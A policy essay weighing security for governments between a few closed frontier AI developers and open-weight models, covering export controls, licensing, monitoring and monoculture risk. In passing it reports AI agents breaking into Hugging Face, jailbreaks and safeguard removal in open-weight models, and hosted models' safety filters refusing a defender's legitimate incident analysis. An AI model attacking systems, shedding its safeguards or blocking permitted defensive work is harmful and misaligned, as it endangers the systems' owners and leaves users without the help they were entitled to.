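# A few known AI developers or an open ecosystem: how governments weigh security

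## Two ways for governments to deal with AI developers

The most capable AI models can help people break into computer networks and may help them make biological weapons, so governments want some say over who uses them. They can work closely with a few companies whose staff and data centres officials know, and rely on those companies to control access. Alternatively, they can accept, and even support, a wide range of developers, many of whom publish models that anyone can download, and focus on defences that work no matter who has the model. The United States is doing some of both.

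Two releases by OpenAI show how much these approaches differ in practice. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners, and on 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), described the request as the first of its kind before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June about 20 companies got the model while everyone else waited. In August 2025, however, OpenAI had published gpt-oss-120b for anyone to copy. A year later, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Neither the government nor OpenAI can take those copies back. The older model is much weaker than GPT-5.6, so the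 comparison is useful for judging control but not much use for judging danger.

### What a developer can do after release

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release components such as the training code and data. Most "open" models in the policy debate are only open-weight, so users can alter them freely but don't know what data they were trained on.

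A frontier developer here means a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, whether or not those models are open. That level keeps rising, so a model that led the field in June may be ordinary by December.

A company that hosts its own model keeps considerable control over it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the main controls: the company can monitor use, limit how many requests a customer makes, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut a customer off, or withdraw the model. OpenAI's announcement of the June release, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes how the monitoring works. While the model writes an answer, smaller programs check the text for signs of hacking or biological misuse. In higher-risk cases, the system can stop the answer partway while a larger model reads the conversation, and it withholds anything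 that breaks the rules. A flag can also trigger a review of the customer's other conversations, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security researcher who asks similar questions for work.

The most drastic measure is to withdraw a model, as Anthropic had to do two weeks before OpenAI's launch. On 12 June the company received an export-control order from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Nobody can withdraw a model in this way when people keep copies on their own machines.

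Hosting does not make a model safe, though. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The company had a commercial reason to say so, since it was defending a model that officials thought someone had jailbroken. But the claim is consistent with how Anthropic and OpenAI both build their safeguards, in layers, on the assumption that some attacks will get through. Hosting does give the developer, and through it the government, a chance to notice a successful attack and respond.

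With open weights that chance mostly disappears. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the developer has no central point from which to watch what people do with their copies. A user can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and *Open Technical Problems* counts thousands of published text models altered for this purpose. Safety filters that come with the download are trivial to switch off. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company hosting a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

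A few weaker levers remain:

- Websites that host models can delete them. This puts off casual wrongdoers, though it does nothing about copies that people already have.
- Developers can build identifying signals into a model, so that investigators can trace altered versions to their source. These signals are hard to preserve once users can change the weights.
- A licence can forbid certain uses. Amazon's licence for its open-weight model Ergo lets people modify and redistribute the model subject to a use policy, according to Business Standard, in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. That helps only against someone whom Amazon can find and sue.

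Many customers use open-weight models through a cloud service instead of running them on their own hardware. Ergo is available through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Amazon can cut off a Bedrock customer, just as OpenAI can cut off one of its own, but the Bedrock customer can then download the weights and keep using the model, given enough hardware.

### Openness and the number of developers

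Whether AI models are open or closed is a separate question from how many developers there are, though people often argue about the two as if they were the same. The US government has testing agreements with five rival developers, all of which sell access to closed models, so a closed field can still have several competitors. An open field can also depend heavily on one supplier. American Action Forum counts more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that people have built from Alibaba's Qwen family, more than the total for Google and Meta combined. Many scattered developers made these models, but they all started from the work of one Chinese company, and developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. The open field also relies heavily on Hugging Face itself, which the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy in August 2026, as UNN reports in *Why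 Trump and Vance intervened in Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026).

The distinction matters because the two properties solve different problems. A ministry that fears losing its only supplier can sign contracts with three closed companies without anyone publishing weights. A ministry that wants to be able to withdraw a dangerous model can, in principle, keep that ability with twenty closed developers, though it will need more staff to deal with them all. But once one developer anywhere publishes a model's weights, officials can no longer recall that level of capability, however well they work with the other developers.

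### The field in December 2026

The leading closed developers are American. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score among publicly available models on 3 December. OpenAI (with its GPT-6 family), Google and Meta were also ahead of every Chinese developer in the ranking described in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware). The US government deals most with these four companies, xAI and Microsoft.

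Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads them, and its rivals include Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's models. France has Mistral, whose current model is Mistral Large 4. American companies have been catching up. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, Nvidia offers Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Meta offers Muse Spark Open. Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested, released its first open-weight model in October. OpenAI, Google and Meta all publish some models but keep their best ones closed.

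In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached that score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Ergo was 177 days behind. The method leaves out models that companies have trained but not released, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best closed laboratories than these figures show.

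An average also hides a lot. In the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, the results depend heavily on the kind of work:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Amazon Ergo (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 75.2 | 77.9 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, scientific computing tasks | 70.2 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Amazon's internal test of very long tasks | 72.6 | 13.1 | 20.5 |

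Amazon ran these tests itself and has a product to sell, but it had no reason to exaggerate the results in the last two rows, where its own model does badly. For security, the narrower estimates matter more than the average. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Tom's Hardware suggests that the general gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months, because their makers are short of advanced chips and American companies have made their own models harder to copy.

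Chinese open-weight models already have many American users. In August, 60 percent of US requests on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure comes from a House committee report that Uren (2026) discusses in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. It leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own computers, as the report says. It also leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the open-weight share of all American use could be higher or lower.

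### Who acts for the US government

No single American agency is in charge of AI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, divides the security work among several agencies, and others act under powers they already had.

| Body | Its part in dealing with AI developers |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic-intelligence agency | Leads the assessment of models' hacking ability; its director decides which ones are "covered frontier models" |
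| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security | Directs the cyber defence of civilian agencies; helps hospitals, banks and utilities to get defensive tools |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the repairs |
| Department of Commerce | Controls exports, including access to some models |
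| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside Commerce | Tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers |
| Department of War (also the Department of Defense) | Protects its own networks; buys and uses AI |

A covered frontier model is one that passes a classified threshold of cyber capability. The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets developers decide whether to give the government early access to such a model. But Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers have no choice about the NSA's assessment.

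CAISI is the developers' more familiar contact. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The department that runs this cooperative testing programme also holds the export powers used to shut down Anthropic's models. The two White House offices that approached OpenAI, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, are another channel. The Congressional Research Service says in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not make clear which organisations should do parts of the technical work or with what resources.

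### Protector, customer and promoter

The picture is untidy partly because the government has three different interests in AI companies. As protector, it wants time to fix weak systems before attackers get a powerful new model, so it favours delaying release and limiting access to a few users. The limits on GPT-5.6 are an example of this.

As customers, governments want the newest models quickly. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Governments also want to set the terms of use, which gives them a reason to keep more than one supplier, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

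As a promoter of industry, the American government wants the country's products to spread. A White House official told Reuters in November that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight models. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, the Straits Times version of the report, adds that Trump and Vice-President Vance intervened to help Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models. The Department of Energy also has a programme to encourage such models. Companies are divided over this policy according to how they make money. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and have expressed scepticism about open weights.

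The two interests conflicted over the summer, when the administration told leading developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. A protector would want these models tested most of all, because nobody can withdraw them after release. Skipping the tests makes sense to a promoter who worries that extra hurdles would leave the market to China. Both interests would be served by another measure the administration is considering, which would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Disclosure would help officials see a possible weakness and also encourage customers to choose American suppliers.

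The main events of 2026, in order:

- 5 May: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June: Commerce restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifts the controls on 30 June, after the company adds safeguards, as the Washington Examiner reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.
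- 26 June: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, all with government approval, according to Axios, in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).
- 20 November: Two Republican committee chairs in the House urge the administration to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, and to help American ones.
- 1 December: Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo, four weeks after Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

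## The security case for a few known developers

In June the Commerce Department took two models off the market by sending an order to one company. People who want governments to work mainly with a few developers would like officials to have that kind of control at every stage, from a model's training to the aftermath of its misuse. They argue that agencies can do things with a handful of companies that they can't do with hundreds, and that the more people are able to release a dangerous model, the more likely it is that one of them will.

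### What officials can do with a handful of companies

Officials first need to know who is building powerful models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers register with a regulator and report on models while still training them. It suggested identifying these developers by their use of very large amounts of computation, which few organisations can afford. The US executive order of June 2026 relies on developers to ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains. That is workable when officials already know every company that might need to ask.

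Officials who know about a model can test it before its public release, an idea that has drawn support from AI executives and US senators. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) quotes Sam Altman telling the US Senate that OpenAI supported risk assessments before release as part of licensing. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told senators "we need a licensing regime" with guarantees of security. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a law that would have made testing a condition of a licence and let regulators audit applicants. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

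Testing takes scarce experts, so the number of developers matters. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI, the testing centre inside the Commerce Department, the main federal institution for frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that under this plan CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. A small agency might keep up with five companies but not with fifty. It would also need the companies' help because, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* notes, the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do.

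Even good tests miss some of a model's abilities. Anderljung and colleagues observed that users keep finding new ones after release, for instance by connecting the model to other software, so it matters whether anyone can still act then. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, and that malicious users have every reason to refuse a fix. Anthropic, by contrast, could still add safeguards to its hosted models after the June order. Amodei wants the government to have a clear legal power to block dangerous models.

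None of this helps if someone steals the weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article published before the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, argues that unreleased models are the most valuable targets. A Chinese company that stole one could train a cheaper model on its outputs, a technique called distillation, and so benefit from American research without paying for it. The article cites a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system and the prosecution of a former Google employee accused of stealing AI trade secrets. It also reports that some experts think commercial security products cannot keep a determined state out of any system connected to the internet.

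The article therefore recommends that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA publish guidance for laboratories, and that a lead agency help them directly, as the Energy Department does for electricity companies. A commentator quoted in the newsletter *Control Plane* says that intelligence agencies will need to run the laboratories' security. The Google case involved an insider, which is an argument for vetting staff, although The Cipher Brief does not propose it. A government could realistically vet the employees who handle the weights at a few companies, but not everyone who contributes to an open project, and it would have little reason to try if the weights are going to be public.

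Vetting would also make it easier to pass on secret warnings. An intelligence service that learns of a planned break-in needs someone at the target with clearance to hear about it. The Cipher Brief suggests copying a programme that gives classified briefings to operators of critical infrastructure. It also suggests that developers share information with the government, because Chinese hackers could otherwise know more about unreleased American models than American officials do.

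Finally, when something goes wrong, investigators need to find whoever made the decisions and kept the records. Seger and colleagues listed liability, fines and licences as ways to enforce safety. Their co-author Mackenzie Arnold, now at the legal research group LawAI, has since called companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting, with power to investigate. Investigators have a harder job when someone has altered an open-weight model, because the original developer, the person who removed the safeguards and the attacker who used the model may be three different parties in three countries.

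Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from a system built around companies like them, and Axios expected Amodei's proposals to draw accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. But people outside these companies also support the security case. Matheny and the two senators don't sell AI models, and Seger's co-authors came mainly from universities and research institutes.

### The unilateralist's curse

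The reason to worry about the number of companies comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several people, any of whom can take a step that affects everybody. All of them want the best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the step would do good or harm, and estimates contain errors. Even if most of them recognize a harmful step and hold back, it will still happen if one person gets it wrong, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for the whole group.

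One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew the design, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and decided that publishing it would do more good than harm. A federal court ordered the magazine not to publish. But a newspaper then printed a letter on the subject, which made it useless to stop the magazine, and the government dropped its case (Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

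The mathematics is short. Call the true value of the step V, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of that error, so F(x) is the chance that the error is no larger than x. The chance that one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one is then:

p = 1 − F(−V)

If N people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is:

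P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which an action's true value, V, is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would wrongly act about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them acts rises to about 50 percent.

The same formula works for theft and accidents, where nobody has misjudged the value of a release. If each developer has a 1 percent chance per year of releasing or losing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 3 percent with 3 developers and about 95 percent with 300. The second row of the table shows the results if each developer's chance is 10 percent.

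| Yearly chance for each developer | 3 developers | 30 developers | 300 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10 percent | 27% | 96% | almost 100% |

These chances are made up, and the 95 percent should be much lower because most developers in a field of 300 could not build a frontier model. If only five could, the yearly chance would be about 5 percent. But the difficulty of building such a model offers less protection after the first release, because people who could never have trained the model can still retrain it to add dangerous abilities.

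The chances also differ between developers. If one of three developers is careless and has a 10 percent chance while the others stay at 1 percent, the total rises from 3 percent to about 12 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the careless one. Which developers are on the list may therefore matter more to a government than how many there are, and it can't remove a careless developer based abroad.

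The chances are also not independent. Developers use much of the same software, so one flaw could expose several of them at once. If they all failed or succeeded together, 300 developers would be no more likely than one to have at least one case in a year, but a year with a case would be far worse because all 300 would fail. Decisions to release can also influence each other, because once one company has published a powerful model, its rivals can say that publishing a similar one adds little danger.

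The weakest assumption in the case for a short list is that each developer's risk stays the same when there are fewer of them. A few companies that hold all the best models will attract more thieves, and more skilled ones. In the table, three developers at 10 percent each are about as risky as thirty at 1 percent, so a tenfold rise in each developer's risk would cancel the benefit of cutting thirty developers to three. Three companies would need a risk of about 63 percent each to be as risky as 300 equally capable developers at 1 percent, but there aren't 300 such developers. Against a more realistic field of ten or thirty, the case for concentration depends on whether the government can protect the companies it relies on.

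Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. People can share their information before deciding, or each can set a higher bar for acting. In their model, each of two people should act only if they estimate the benefit to be above 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it to be above 1. Alternatively, everyone can defer to a common rule, such as a law, and a licensing office would be one way to do that. But Bostrom and colleagues note that national laws can recreate the problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the step will allow it. An American licence, for example, would not bind the Chinese companies Moonshot or Alibaba.

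The curse also works in reverse. If any one of several people can veto a step, the most pessimistic of them decides, and too many good steps get blocked. This is a risk for the United States, where the White House and the Commerce Department have both held up models by different routes. Even with only a few developers, too few models could be released if many officials can each block them.

The historical record is a further difficulty. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is "not at all clear" that more conformity would have made the past go better. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong to do so. They suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some rashness did them good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*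 rejects the argument on the basis of their admission. The curse is probably real, but it is only a reason to prevent releases that would do harm overall, and it doesn't help officials identify them. Seger and colleagues, who wanted some models kept closed, agreed that open release had brought large net benefits up to then.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for supervising frontier developers, and much of the later debate took the same form. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once people are using it, and that models spread quickly. Training a leading model then cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one was vastly cheaper, so many more people could misuse a model than could make one. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model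 in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week.

Their minimum standards were risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, release conditions based on risk, and continued monitoring. Licensing was one way to enforce these. They also considered a supervisor with power to punish violations, and they warned against stifling innovation. The contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim.

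Seger and colleagues applied similar reasoning to open weights. They thought some future models would be too risky to publish "at least initially", but might become safe as society's defences improved. In the meantime, developers could release models in stages, or give researchers and auditors special access without handing over the weights. Both groups were writing mostly about future models. Anderljung and colleagues said the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety.

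By 2026 American officials were acting on such risks, but they intervened company by company instead of through the published standards that the 2023 proposals had called for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) both described the result as de facto licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supported a government power to block unsafe models but called this version the worst kind of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release. The administration reportedly completed a framework for covered models in early August and kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

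OpenAI has become more cautious about licensing since Altman's testimony. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, it said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI still wants mandatory tests but, unlike Anthropic, does not want them to come with the power to block models.

The larger change is that leads are now shorter. Anderljung and colleagues expected other developers to match a new model in one to two years, but the best open-weight models now trail the public closed ones by about three months on general tests. OpenAI itself now writes that advanced abilities will not stay confined to a few laboratories. It describes a limited "defenders window", in which people protecting computer systems can use the best models before everyone has something similar. This is a more modest case for supervising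 a few developers than the one made in 2023. Supervision would give officials time to repair weak systems, and its value would depend entirely on how much they repaired in that time.

### What a lawful licence would need

Mark and Scher examine how American law would treat "approval regulation", under which a company must show that its product is safe before putting it on the market. Aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors are already regulated this way. For AI, a regulator could require approval to train a model, to publish its weights or to offer it as a hosted service.

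The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is the obvious legal obstacle. Mark and Scher think it probably covers training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. Their main precedent, a 1990s case over a mathematician's encryption program, does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech.

Even if weights did count as speech, a licensing system could survive if it had four safeguards:

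- clear standards for approving or refusing a model
- prompt decisions
- a right to go to court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The American arrangements of 2026 would fit badly with this list if a court ever treated them as a licence. The threshold for a covered model is classified, so a developer can't know the standard it has to meet. Courts would also be stricter about tests that target the content of a model's text, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, and the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could succeed, because the Supreme Court has accepted limits on speech to fight terrorism without proof that an attack was imminent.

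They see a bigger obstacle in administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied against the Environmental Protection Agency in 2022, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. No agency has that permission for AI models in general. Just Security likewise argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that no statute authorized. The June order to Anthropic relied instead on Commerce's existing power over exports.

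A new law would not solve everything, because agencies take time to issue rules. After an agency drafts an important rule, the White House budget office can review it for up to 90 days. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can review the final version for up to 90 more days. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, more than twice as long as the current general lead of closed models over open-weight ones. Congress could shorten the process, and rules on military or foreign affairs are exempt from public comment. But a faster process would give developers and the public less chance to object to a bad rule.

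### Why states like chokepoints

Officials were drawn to having a small number of companies they could control long before AI. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why by examining the networks that carry money and information around the world. These networks tend to develop hubs, even though they may look decentralised. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, a service becomes more useful as more people join it, and a central exchange is cheaper to run. Companies build the hubs to make money, and governments later find other uses for them.

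A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect". It can also limit or punish others' use of it, which they call the "chokepoint effect". SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers, has allowed the United States and its allies to do both. On the internet, the United States could get information from the big American companies but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off. Besides owning the hub, a state therefore needs laws and agencies that can give orders to the company running it.

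A company that hosts a leading AI model is a similar hub, because requests pass through its computers and it can refuse customers. An article in Just Security applies the chokepoint effect to the June order, though it is mainly about the power this gives the White House and its favoured companies. The export controls on Anthropic's models the same month used such a chokepoint, and Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine* that they shocked Europe.

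The theory also gives reasons for caution about the security case. A chokepoint works only when it is very hard to go around, and Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities that many suppliers sell without a shared network. Open-weight models that people run on their own machines are closer to those commodities. Someone who loses access to a hosted model can download an open-weight one, and will lose little if it is nearly as good for the job.

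A state that controls a hub also has a reason to dislike even harmless alternatives, because every alternative weakens its control. Security officials' stated preference for a few closed developers is therefore weak evidence that the public would be safer with them, since officials would probably want the same thing for surveillance or sanctions.

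## The security case for many developers and open models

Concentrating AI in a few companies lets officials control it but also creates points of failure. People who want many developers argue that if a country runs its hospitals, power grids and armed forces on a few companies' models, attackers have a short list of targets. The country also has to trust those companies, and its own government, to keep the models running.

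### The open letter of July 2026

The best-known statement of this view is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on Microsoft's website on 24 July 2026. A week earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Policymakers in Washington then raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, as Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. The letter doesn't mention China, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to head off American limits on open weights. He thought it was reasonable to worry about such limits after the government's treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

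Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies among the signatories on the first day, Cybersecurity Dive reported 76 on 27 July, and Microsoft's page listed more than 270 as of 3 August. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Palantir signed, and OpenAI joined late, but Anthropic did not sign.

Much of the letter is about economic growth, but it makes four claims that bear on security:

- A few closed models become single points of failure, because someone can breach or misuse them, or they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.
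- Researchers outside the company can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
- Customers who hold the weights control their own data and can run the model wherever they like, so no supplier can lock them in.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they don't think this justifies a ban.

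Supporters of open models already had an example. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. Its staff first tried to use hosted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) later identified those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, according to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026).

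This is good evidence that a defender can need its own model, but it doesn't settle whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The filters caused the trouble, and a hosting company could agree in advance to relax them for known security teams. Those teams would still have to send the company their attack logs, including any stolen credentials, and Hugging Face was glad to avoid doing that. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

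On 27 July, 37 companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for cyber defence. Its launch statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, is more moderate than some of the public argument. The members want both closed and open models and object to "blanket restrictions" on the most capable open ones.

### When a supplier fails

A recent example of a single point of failure came in June, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and all their customers lost access for more than two weeks. A company running an open-weight model on its own computers would have been unaffected. The newsletter Resilient Cyber says part of the appeal of GLM 5.2 is that no government order can turn it off, along with its price, which is about one-sixth that of the closed alternatives. Closed developers appeal to officials mainly because a dangerous model can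 be withdrawn, but that power is also a risk for anyone who depends on the model.

A second closed supplier can also protect against this risk. The June order affected one company, and its customers could have moved to OpenAI or Google if they had prepared to. An open-weight backup is more useful against events that affect every closed supplier at once, such as a general order or a price rise that they all follow.

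Holding the weights also doesn't make a customer independent, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which many organisations rent. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the cloud computing market in early 2024. All three have signed the letter. A hospital that replaces a closed model with an open one on a rented machine can change its model supplier more easily, but it still depends on a cloud company and, in many cases, on Nvidia's chips. Corrigan treats computing power as the industry's first chokepoint. The letter's signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, and much of any money spent on that would probably go to companies that signed it.

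### The danger of a digital monoculture

Corrigan, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is more concerned with how similar the models are than with who holds the weights. He warns that the American industry could become a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same vulnerabilities and blind spots. He says Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all spent years building ever-larger language models. A flaw in that approach could therefore affect all of them.

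Having several AI models to fall back on provides less protection if the same problem can make them all fail. In a hypothetical example, a hospital can use any of three models, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, all three will fail on the same day about once in a million days. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three, they will fail together about once in a thousand days, and adding more models with the same weakness will hardly help.

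A monoculture also leaves companies open to surprise. Corrigan argues that American companies had concentrated on approaches that needed vast computing power, so the cheaper methods of the Chinese company DeepSeek caught them off guard. He compares the American companies to the carmakers in Detroit's position in the 1970s, when American manufacturers lost ground to small Japanese cars. He also points to AT&T, which invented the answering machine but kept it off the market for fear of hurting its telephone business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement opened more than 7,800 of AT&T's patents to other companies, and economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 percent.

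Corrigan cites the outage of July 2024, when a fault at the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. The outage shows the danger of relying on one product, but not that rival products share the same flaws. Corrigan argues mainly from history and economics, but to test the monoculture argument properly, researchers would need to measure how often the leading models fail on the same inputs.

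Corrigan's argument also isn't necessarily a case for open weights. Three closed models trained separately by rival companies could be more varied than the thousands of models built from Alibaba's Qwen. A government worried about monoculture should therefore ask where its models come from and how they were trained, whether or not the weights are public. Corrigan wants large and small companies to try different methods. He accepts that the large ones are a critical asset against China and that too much competition can reduce innovation.

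### What a defence ministry would gain

*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, made the military case for open models. American defence suppliers merged heavily in the 1990s, which left the Pentagon with fewer companies to buy from. Dahlgren feared that the high cost of training large models would leave it with few AI suppliers too. If good open models were available, smaller contractors could adapt them and compete for military work without training their own.

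The brief emphasises maintenance most. A military AI system may need retraining as conditions change, sometimes on government data. If the model is closed, the ministry has to rely on the developer, which is unlikely to let another contractor change the weights, whereas an open model lets the ministry invite bids from anyone competent. The Pentagon already applies this reasoning to hardware. In a programme worth nearly $70 billion for a new assault aircraft, the US Army turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion lower and chose a company that offered full access to the technical data needed for maintenance.

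An open model can also run on the ministry's own computers, including ones with no outside connection. Secrets stay inside the ministry, and officials don't have to certify an outside developer as well as the contractor. The developer of a closed model could agree to install it on military machines too, but the ministry would still depend on that developer for changes. Contractors can also adapt open models to jobs that commercial developers neglect, such as flight control or combining intelligence reports. In 2024, open models already led most rankings of models that search documents by meaning.

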